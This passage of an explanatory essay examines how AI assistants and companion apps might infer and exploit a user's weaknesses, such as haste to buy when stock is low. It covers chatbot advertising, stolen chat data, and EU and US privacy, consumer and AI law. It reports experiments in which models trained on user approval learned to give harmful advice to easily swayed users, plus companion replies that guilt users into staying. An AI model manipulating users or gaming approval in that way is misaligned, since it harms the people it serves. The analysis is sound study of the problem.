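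It is also unclear whether anyone at these companies chose the replies. A company could have put them in the companion's instructions, or training on session length could have produced them. The language model might also be imitating clingy characters from fiction, and on some apps users create the characters. Fear of losing customers may not be enough to stop these replies. When the researchers asked 1,137 other people to imagine receiving them, the needy and forceful ones made people more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not.

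### Advertising and instructions to sell

Advertisers do intend to influence what users buy. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, see labeled ads below replies. OpenAI is also testing ads on the screen where users wait for an image.

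According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system always uses the current conversation, along with basic details such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, the assistant's memory, and how the user reacted to earlier ads. Users can turn personalisation off, or turn off only the use of past chats and memory. They can also avoid ads on the free plan by accepting fewer messages and features.

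The rules are stricter in Europe, where OpenAI did not offer personalised ads at first. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires the user's consent to use past chats for ads. Without consent, ads can still depend on the current chat, location, device type and time of day. If Ana, who shops late in the evening, asks about a coat at half past ten, the question and the time may be enough to target an ad at her.

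*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model helps choose ads by working out what the user wants over several messages. Advertisers can influence the choice too. The news site 404 Media bought two ads to see how, and *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that an advertiser can describe in ordinary words the conversations it wants to target. It can also upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts, but the list must match at least 25,000 users before the advertiser can aim ads at them. A large clothing shop could therefore upload a list of customers who buy quickly when stock is low. The shop would hold the user model, and ChatGPT wouldn't need any notes about Ana's haste.

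OpenAI also receives information about users from other websites. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) examines the tracking code that advertisers install on their sites. The code sends OpenAI details of the pages a person visits, along with an identifier that OpenAI can connect to a ChatGPT account. The paper does not show that OpenAI uses this connection to choose ads.

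OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see chats or memories, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. Its *Ad policies* (2026) require ads to be truthful and keep them out of some conversations, including those about gambling and those that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, serious health problems, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship.

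These exclusions cover people in distress but don't specifically address ordinary biases. Ana is not in hardship, and an ad that truthfully says "only two left" would probably comply with every rule on the list. OpenAI says the system selects ads partly by their expected "outcomes". If those include clicks or purchases, the system could learn that people who write like Ana respond to urgent ads at night, without anyone intending to exploit her haste. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens. There is solid evidence that conversations help determine which ads people see, but none yet that the ads exploit weaknesses.

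In Ana's case the company earns a commission, so the sales pitch can appear in the reply itself. OpenAI's rules forbid advertisers from influencing replies in this way. Experiments by Greubel and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues leave little doubt that such a pitch would work.

### Access by other people

A company with good intentions can still lose control of what it knows. It might sell its records, hackers might steal them, or a new owner might buy the company and change its policies. Hackers obtained data on 6.9 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2023, and after the company went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer of its business also acquired its customers' data. OpenAI says it never sells users' data to advertisers, but it could change that policy. Cox notes that contractors for OpenAI have also read real users' chats as part of their job.

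An outsider could work out a user's weaknesses from their chats, even without a ready-made list. Jain and colleagues used a fairly simple set of prompts to turn raw conversations into memory profiles, and the students mostly found the models' descriptions of their personalities accurate. Anyone who obtained a year of Ana's chats could profile her the same way, then send her a message about the last coat in her size with a link to a fake shop.

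Here the person who exploits her does so deliberately, whatever the company intended. Thefts and transfers of personal data are well documented, but there appears to be no published case of someone using an assistant's stolen memory to exploit a person's biases.

### Which routes need an explicit user model

| Route | What the people involved want | Does it need an explicit user model? |
|---|---|---|
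| Training on approval | The company wants satisfied users | No, clues in the conversation can be enough |
| Sycophancy | The company wants replies that feel personal | No, but a memory profile with an instruction to personalise made it much worse in three of five models |
| Engagement | The company wants longer sessions | No, it happened with new accounts and new chats |
| Advertising | The advertiser and the company want a sale | Not for ads based on the current chat, but ads based on memory or customer lists use one |
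| Access by others | The outsider may want to defraud the user | No, old conversations are enough to build one |

Williams and colleagues repeated the counselling experiment to test whether the model needed the notes that called some users gullible. In these versions, half of the users were gameable. When the researchers removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. When the hints were faint, it had trouble targeting these users after one message but not after two.

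In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so its mistakes also hurt people who would not have rewarded the bad advice.

The researchers also tried notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to give harmful advice to people who owned things like a lucky red armband. The note about when Ana shops could work the same way if people who shop after ten in the evening tend to approve of being told to buy.

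## What privacy law says about inferring and keeping a person's weaknesses

Suppose Ana has never told her AI assistant that she rushes, but she suspects the company has inferred it. She asks the company to show her what it holds, correct it and delete it. Her rights depend first on whether an inferred estimate like "over-responds to scarcity" counts as her personal data.

### Is the estimate her data?

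A score for how a user responds to scarcity is almost certainly personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the Court of Justice of the European Union takes this to include opinions. In 2017 the court ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data because they expressed a view of his performance and could affect him. The score likewise expresses a view of the user and affects how the company treats them.

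The court had taken a narrower view in 2014, when it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, though the facts in it were. A company might use that ruling to argue that the reasoning behind a score is not personal data, but it would struggle to argue the same about the score itself.

Estimating a person's weaknesses is profiling, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences, reliability or behaviour. The GDPR allows profiling if the company has a legal basis for it, usually consent, a contract that can't be performed without the processing, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override.

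### Purpose and accuracy

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. This rule, called purpose limitation, comes closest of any in the GDPR to separating help from exploitation. If the company recorded Ana's haste so that it could help her stay within her budget, using that record to sell her coats looks like a clear breach, because it defeats the original purpose.

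But the company chooses which purposes to declare. The EU's privacy authorities warned in 2013 that a phrase like "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. A careful company would list "budgeting advice" and "recommending partner offers" from the start. Each would need its own legal basis, and Ana could object to the second, but purpose limitation alone would no longer stop the company from using the same data for both.

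The purposes for which a company uses personal data can also change when the company is sold. The companion app Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and the legal scholar Andelka Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that its users' intimate conversations could be sold. The GDPR would bind a buyer that served European users, but those users would have to discover a new use of their data before they could complain about it.

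Article 5 also requires data to be accurate. If Ana's entry reads "bought within ten minutes on eight of ten occasions", anyone can check it against the log. "Over-responds to scarcity" implies a standard for how much she should respond, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish what she really wants. The accuracy rule is therefore harder to satisfy for the judgement an assistant needs to help her than for the prediction a seller needs. A company that stores only "80% likely to buy" may have a record that is perfectly accurate and very useful for exploiting her.

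### When a weakness counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Psychological weakness isn't one of these categories. A bias that nearly everyone shares doesn't count as health data either, because it reveals nothing about a person's physical or mental health.

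But the same records can reveal an illness. Suppose Ana buys nothing for a month and then places thirty orders over three nights, apparently without sleeping. A psychiatrist might suspect a manic episode, and a capable language model could make the same guess. In an older customer, repeated orders for the same kettle might suggest dementia.

In August 2022, the CJEU held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20) that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which others can learn a sensitive fact through what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard translates as an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. The authorities published parts of the declarations online, and another law firm, Pinsent Masons, explains that publishing the name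 of someone's spouse can reveal that person's sexual orientation.

The deduction does not have to be certain. In 2024 the court held that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else.

It is unclear whether a chat history counts as health data whenever someone could deduce an illness from it, or only once the company has done so. On the first reading, almost any long chat history is health data, and the company needs explicit consent or another exception to keep it. On the second, the company can keep the same history as long as it doesn't make the deduction. The 2022 ruling supports the first, broader reading. Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, advise companies that deleting sensitive fields may not be enough, because they also have to check for proxies and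 inferences, which are particularly hard to eliminate from machine learning. But the cases about a spouse's name and a medicine order involved fairly simple deductions, and no published ruling appears to concern a score for a cognitive bias.

A note that Ana may have bipolar disorder is health data, and a note that she "shops compulsively" probably is too. A note that she "buys fast when stock is low" probably isn't, unless it is kept with other records that together suggest an illness. The strictest rules therefore protect her from inferences about illness but mostly don't cover inferences about her ordinary haste, which may be just as valuable to a seller.

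### Automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was the decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

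The court also wanted to close a gap. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to explain the logic to the applicant, and the bank, which did have to explain it, didn't know it. The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, people don't have to invoke it themselves.

In 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian customer from getting a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh the customer's interest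 in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

Article 22 would very likely apply if the company sold Ana's haste score to a lender that nearly always refused instalment plans to people with high scores. It is much less likely to apply when the assistant uses the score to decide whether to open with "only two left", because choosing a sentence rarely affects someone as much as refusing them a loan. The EU's privacy authorities took this view of most targeted advertising in guidance they finalised in 2018. They added that an advertisement can have a serious enough effect, and one factor they listed was the use of knowledge about the target's vulnerabilities. Their example was someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees offers of high-interest loans. Pressure to buy one coat is far less serious than that, though a year of such pressure on someone in debt might be serious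 enough.

### What the EU may change

None of these rules had changed by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the package's changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), but the GDPR changes are in a separate proposal. The member states agreed their position on that proposal on 21 October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament expects to have its own in February. Negotiations can begin only then.

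The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data would have the widest effect of the changes, but it looks unlikely to survive. Under the proposal, information could fall outside the definition even if someone could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition. The Commission had already decided to leave the definition of special categories alone, according to Brandstätter (2025) in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

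A new article on AI could matter more for user models. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Rudl, more cautiously, says the text would let a company train AI on data that has not been pseudonymised where this serves its legitimate interest, and would give people a right to object. If noyb is right, a company could defend a profile of Ana's haste simply because an AI system uses it. Even then, she would keep her absolute right to object to direct marketing, unless the final law removes it.

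The proposal could also weaken access requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases about workers. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the platform's systems affected their work. Under the proposal, an employer could resist such a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for a dispute. A shop could make the same argument if Ana wanted her profile to claim her money back.

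The study also found that, under the Commission's version, Uber could more easily have defended its automated decisions to deactivate drivers as necessary for its contracts. However, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states kept changes to the handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

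### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. People can see and correct details they gave a company, such as an address, but they have much less control over what the company infers from them. The right to take data elsewhere covers only data that the person provided, correction works poorly for predictions that nobody can verify, and companies can cite trade secrets to resist requests for an explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt traced the problem partly to the court's view, in cases such as those about the exam script and the residence permits, that data protection law isn't meant for checking whether an assessment is sound.

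"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right for high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

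The requirement of relevance matters most for Ana. An estimate of her haste is relevant to budgeting advice. The company could truthfully say it is also relevant to selling, so it would have to defend the inference as acceptable for that purpose too. A test of statistical reliability alone would help her little, because her problem is that the estimate is accurate.

One objection is that existing law already does much of this, and the rulings on SCHUFA and the Austrian phone contract have strengthened that objection since 2019. But those rulings depend on Article 22, which usually won't cover a sales message. Another objection, based on freedom of expression, is that a shopkeeper may privately think a customer impulsive, and it isn't obvious why a company should have to justify the same opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that such interests need balancing, and the comparison is weaker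 for a company that keeps a score for each of millions of people and acts on it automatically.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that almost any data can reveal something sensitive once a capable system analyses it, so the law should regulate harm and risk instead of kinds of data. This objection applies more to Article 9 than to the proposed right, which already takes purposes into account. However, the right requires a company to know which inferences it has made. That was realistic for credit scores, but a language model that reads Ana's four harmless notes and adjusts its tone may draw dozens of conclusions in one reply without recording any, and nobody could write a justification for each.

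### California and other US states

California's privacy statute is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile reflecting a consumer's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes", among other traits. A score for scarcity bias fits this definition closely. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that consumers may see such inferences even if the business generated them internally or from public sources. A business may protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but it can't withhold an inference just by calling the inference a trade secret.

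The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only personal information that the business collected *from* the consumer. A company could argue that it must delete Ana's chats on request but may keep a score it worked out itself.

California's new rules on automated decisions won't help Ana much either. From January 2027, businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions (those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare) must give notice, explain the system on request and generally let people opt out. The rules expressly exclude advertising, so they don't cover the assistant that hurries her into buying a coat, though they do cover the lender that refuses her credit.

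Some other states go further on particular points. Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling behind a significant decision and learn what they could have done to get a different decision. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from ordinary data, including by machine learning, and lets people sue. That law could cover Ana's thirty orders in three nights if a company used them to infer an illness.

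### The Replika decision

Regulators have so far acted against conversational AI for more basic failures. Replika is a "virtual friend" app that its maker, the San Francisco company Luka, says can improve users' emotional wellbeing. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy, citing specific risks to children (Insurance Journal, *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million*, 2025). It fined Luka 5 million euros in a decision of 10 April 2025.

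The Garante found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of users' information. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that the privacy policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and legal authorisation without matching any of them to a particular use. The Garante also found the policy inadequate in other respects.

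Its findings on age were separate. Luka had said that minors could not use Replika, but until the same date it had no way to check users' ages. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board of European privacy authorities, adds that the age checks Luka introduced later were still deficient. The problem with age checks therefore continued, whereas the finding on legal basis concerned past conduct. News reports often combine the two findings, which makes the case look more like a child protection matter than it was.

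The Garante did not rule on whether Replika could infer that a user was lonely or easily made to feel guilty, or on how it could use that inference. But the decision suggests that Ana's company must state its legal basis separately for budgeting advice, sales and training. The Garante opened a new investigation into how Luka trained Replika's model, and its announcement, *AI*, notes a pending court challenge to the fine.

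### Ana asks for her profile

Ana lives in the EU, so the company must normally answer her request within one month and free of charge. Under Article 15 she can ask for a copy of her data, the purposes it is used for, and the names of anyone who has received it.

| What the company holds | What she can see | What she can correct | What she can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | The score and the message log behind it | Errors in the log | The score's use for marketing, and usually the score if it has no other valid purpose |
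| A written memory | Every entry, including any that the settings page leaves out | Wrong or outdated entries | The entries, though the chats and receipts behind them need a separate request |
| An implicit user model | The chats and notes that feed it, but probably not the guess itself | The chats and notes | The chats and notes, but not the network's ability to guess again |

The earlier formula gave Ana a scarcity score of 0.65, based on eight purchases after ten low-stock messages. If the log shows that her sister made three of those purchases on a shared account, Article 16 lets Ana correct it. That leaves five purchases after seven messages, and the score falls to (5 + 5) / (7 + 10), or about 0.59. She can't have the score changed to 0.3 just because she dislikes it. In Nowak's case, the court likewise said that the right to correct data doesn't let a candidate rewrite wrong answers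 after the exam.

Whether a customer can have a company delete its score of her weaknesses depends on why the company keeps it. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it uses the score for direct marketing, she can object under Article 21, and the company must stop without weighing its interests against hers. The company may still keep purchase records for its accounts and could recalculate the score from them in seconds, so the ban on using the score for marketing protects her more than the deletion does.

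A formal request should give Ana more of the written memory than the settings page does, since the summary there may be incomplete. If the entry "buys fast when stock is low" is wrong, she can ask the company to correct it or to add her explanation.

Privacy law is hardest to apply to the implicit user model. If the network contains a guess that Ana is in a hurry, there is a good argument that the guess is personal data because it relates to her, but it may last only while the model produces a reply. No published decision appears to require a company to extract such guesses in response to an access request, and a company would surely argue that doing so is disproportionate.

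If the company has also trained the network on her chats, some information about her may remain in it. The European authorities said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Since 2025, California's statute has explicitly recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, though that leaves open how a company should remove one person's information.

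### What consent can do

Consent could let Ana accept the warning and refuse the sales pitch. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given, so a company that relies on it should ask about the two uses separately and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Explicit consent can also permit the use of health data. An assistant would need that data if Ana wanted it to watch for signs of a manic episode.

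But the other rules still apply when Ana consents. Her data must be accurate and processed fairly, and her agreement to a profile wouldn't make every use of it lawful under consumer and AI law. The company also can't easily inform her about conclusions it hasn't reached yet. When Ana agreed to let the assistant remember her purchases, perhaps neither she nor the company knew that they would reveal her haste.

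The assistant can choose when to ask for consent and how to word the request. If Ana agrees to most things after ten in the evening when an offer is about to expire, the company could ask her then, using its model of her to get her permission to use that model.

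## What consumer and AI law say about using a person's weaknesses

Even if Ana agreed to let the company keep a record of her haste, consumer law and AI law limit how it may use that record. For example, the assistant might open a reply with "only two left" because it predicts that these words will make her buy the coat. Consumer law treats this much more harshly if the warehouse actually holds two hundred in her size than if the figure is true, even though her haste and the company's reason for choosing the words are the same in both cases.

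### Unfair selling in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business that sells to consumers in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. It blacklists practices that are always unfair, bans misleading and aggressive practices, and has a general clause for other unfair practices.

Item 7 of the directive's blacklist covers the lie. It bans false statements that a product will be available only for a very limited time, if the seller makes them to get an immediate decision. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive applies this item to fake timers and false claims of limited stock. A regulator would not have to show that Ana believed the lie or lost money.

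A true statement can still mislead because of how it is presented. In 2019 Booking.com promised the European Commission and national authorities that it would make clear that "last room available" referred only to rooms on its own site. A seller has the same problem if "only two left" describes the stock in one warehouse and a delivery is due on Thursday.

If only two coats really are left, the case against the company has to rest mainly on the ban on aggressive practices. These include undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. In 2019 the Court of Justice applied this test to Orange Polska, a Polish phone company whose couriers waited while customers signed their contracts. It held that waiting alone was not aggressive but could become so if, for example, the courier said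 that anyone who signed later would get worse terms. The assistant's message may hurry Ana in a similar way, although nobody is standing at her door and she can close the chat window.

Courts usually judge a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Such a person might read "only two left" on a coat and still compare it with others. If a seller could foresee that the practice would affect a group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", courts consider the average member of that group instead. Ana doesn't clearly belong to any such group.

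Ana has a stronger argument under the 2021 guidance. It says vulnerability can depend on context, and it allows an authority to judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person the seller targeted. Using information about a consumer's vulnerabilities can also amount to undue influence. One of the guidance's examples is a trader that knows a customer has bought games of chance and sends them similar offers to exploit the habit. Ana's case is close to this, with nearly sold-out clothes in place of the games, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

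A 2024 Court of Justice ruling gives it some support. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, had sold unrelated insurance along with its loans. The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together was not automatically unfair, so showing that a seller benefits from a bias is not enough to prove unfairness. If an authority does find such a practice unfair, it may order a reasonable waiting period, which for Ana could probably be one night, provided that no milder remedy would work as well.

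The true statement is therefore open to challenge but far from clearly illegal. The company can reply that customers want to know when something is running out, and that Ana might complain if it withheld the stock figure. Its position is weaker if it shows the figure only to customers who rush, does so only late in the evening, and leaves out the returns it knows about.

### The Digital Services Act

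Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act seems to address this problem directly. It forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform can break this rule without making a false statement.

Ana can make little use of Article 25. It applies to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, as a marketplace does with other sellers' listings. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that description well. Even if a marketplace ran the assistant, Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. Selling a coat to a consumer falls under the directive, so on a literal reading Article 25 doesn't apply, whether the assistant lies or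 tells the truth.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing paid advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health. The ban applies even if the user consents, whereas under the GDPR consent can make such profiling lawful. If a marketplace inferred a manic episode from thirty orders in three nights and used that inference to choose advertisements, it would break this rule even if every advertisement were accurate. An estimate of ordinary haste is probably not sensitive data, so the ban would not cover advertisements based on it.

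### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and prohibits a short list of AI practices. Violations can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Point (a) concerns manipulation and sets three conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
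3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The lie about the coats is a deceptive technique, and the true statement could count as a manipulative one. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission explains that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence, and gives personalised persuasion as an example. The guidelines also cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback, as the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did, even if nobody at the company planned it.

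A technique causes material distortion if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. If Ana had already decided to buy the coat and the stock figure only made her order it before dinner, the company could argue that nothing important changed. The distortion is clear if she would otherwise have slept on it and lost interest. The law covers a system's objective as well as its effect, so a company that trained its assistant to trigger hurried purchases could not defend itself by arguing that the method works poorly.

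Ana's claim is most likely to fail on the requirement of significant harm. The harm can be financial or psychological, and under the guidelines authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One unwanted coat is a small loss, and EU law lets Ana return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The AI Act would therefore probably not prohibit even the lie if it happened only once.

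Repetition could make a small harm significant, since the act's recitals cover harm that accumulates over time. If the assistant brings about thirty hurried purchases in a year and each leaves Ana 20 euros worse off, she loses 600 euros. That may not be significant for someone with a comfortable salary, but it could be for someone who then can't pay the heating bill. No published decision appears to set a threshold for significant harm.

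Point (b) prohibits exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, even without a manipulative technique, but it requires material distortion and significant harm. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Scarcity bias is due to none of these, since healthy, wealthy, middle-aged adults have it too. The recitals' examples of people in a specific situation are those living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. According to the guidelines, temporary hardship such as heavy debt can also qualify, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely.

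Some people who shop like Ana would qualify. Bipolar disorder can be a disability, and an assistant that exploited someone's manic episodes would be exploiting a vulnerability caused by it. Debt is less straightforward, because if Ana were deep in debt, the company could argue that her debts didn't cause her haste and only made its consequences worse.

The narrow list has an advantage, because an authority can establish someone's age or income more easily than their biases. A ban on exploiting any bias would also cover most advertising. The recitals protect common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other law. This helps the company if it told Ana the truth and broke no consumer rule, but not if it lied.

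### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all member states. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the existing rules predate personalisation and the data economy. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply only 12 months after the final law entered into force. For now, the 2005 directive governs Ana's case.

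The proposal would add ten dark patterns to the blacklist, one of which concerns scarcity. Accounts differ on what that ban would cover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) both describe a ban on false claims that a product is almost sold out. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes the banned practice as creating an impression of scarcity and doesn't mention falsehood. If the ban covers only false claims, it adds little for Ana, because lying about scarcity is already illegal.

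The new general ban in Article 10 could do more, because it would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but without the restriction to platforms or the exclusion that makes Article 25 useless to Ana. Whether the ban covers a true stock figure would depend on what "manipulate" means, and the company could argue that a sentence in a chat is content and not part of an interface.

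The proposal also rewrites the test for vulnerable consumers. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it includes any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, discusses the change in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", and stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them.

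Both views have some merit, because the new wording is broader than the text of the old directive but may be narrower than the 2021 guidance. The guidance covers vulnerability that depends on context, even if it is not grave, and being tired after ten in the evening is hardly a grave vulnerability. DSA Observatory (2026) had recommended a rule that would have helped Ana more, under which exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability would itself breach the professional diligence required of traders. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from Europe's main consumer federation, asked for a definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. The Commission instead kept the substance of the general clause.

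It also dropped a more relevant rule, a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in its impact assessment. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 of the proposal bans only profiling-based advertising that uses sensitive data or targets people the trader knows to be minors. Article 13 would protect vulnerable adults from some harmful personalised prices. It might therefore apply to a company that charged Ana more because she rushes, but it would not apply to one that used her haste to sell to her at the normal price.

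Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, including a shop's own assistant. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers at William Fry explain that consumers could let such software buy without asking them each time. But a provider that is paid for proposing a contract must disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation for that purchase. The lawyers compare this requirement to a duty of loyalty.

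If Ana's assistant can place orders, this rule would apply to the coat whether or not the stock figure is true. It might not help her much, because the assistant would ask for confirmation within the same few minutes of the evening, when Ana is likely to say yes. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, telling people that the chatbot's owner had a financial interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence either.

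### The FTC Act and the Amazon settlement

The United States has no general law against exploiting a consumer's weaknesses. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A false claim that only two items are left easily meets this test. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. This doesn't help when the claim is true, because Ana understands it correctly.

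A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. It doesn't have to involve a false statement. The FTC explained in 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so thousands of unwanted coats could count. The company would reply that Ana could have waited until morning, or returned the coat if the shop accepts returns. The FTC could answer that the company timed its message so that she wouldn't wait. In the same 1980 statement, the FTC said it was concerned with sellers who take advantage of obstacles to consumers' free decisions. But to accept that argument here, a court would have to treat a true sentence as such an obstacle, which would be a considerable step.

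The FTC's case over Amazon Prime is an example of a strong claim about design. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its paid membership without their informed consent. At checkout, the button to accept Prime was prominent and the option to decline was harder to find. Cancelling took four pages and six clicks. Amazon employees reportedly called the process "Iliad", after the long Greek poem about the Trojan War.

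In September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a law on subscriptions and similar offers, by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. A few days later Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds). It also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel.

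Three differences make this case a weak precedent for Ana. Many Prime customers allegedly didn't know they were joining, whereas Ana knows she is buying a coat. The FTC could seek a penalty under the subscription law, but that law doesn't cover a single purchase, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. Amazon's checkout also worked without a model of anyone's personal weaknesses.

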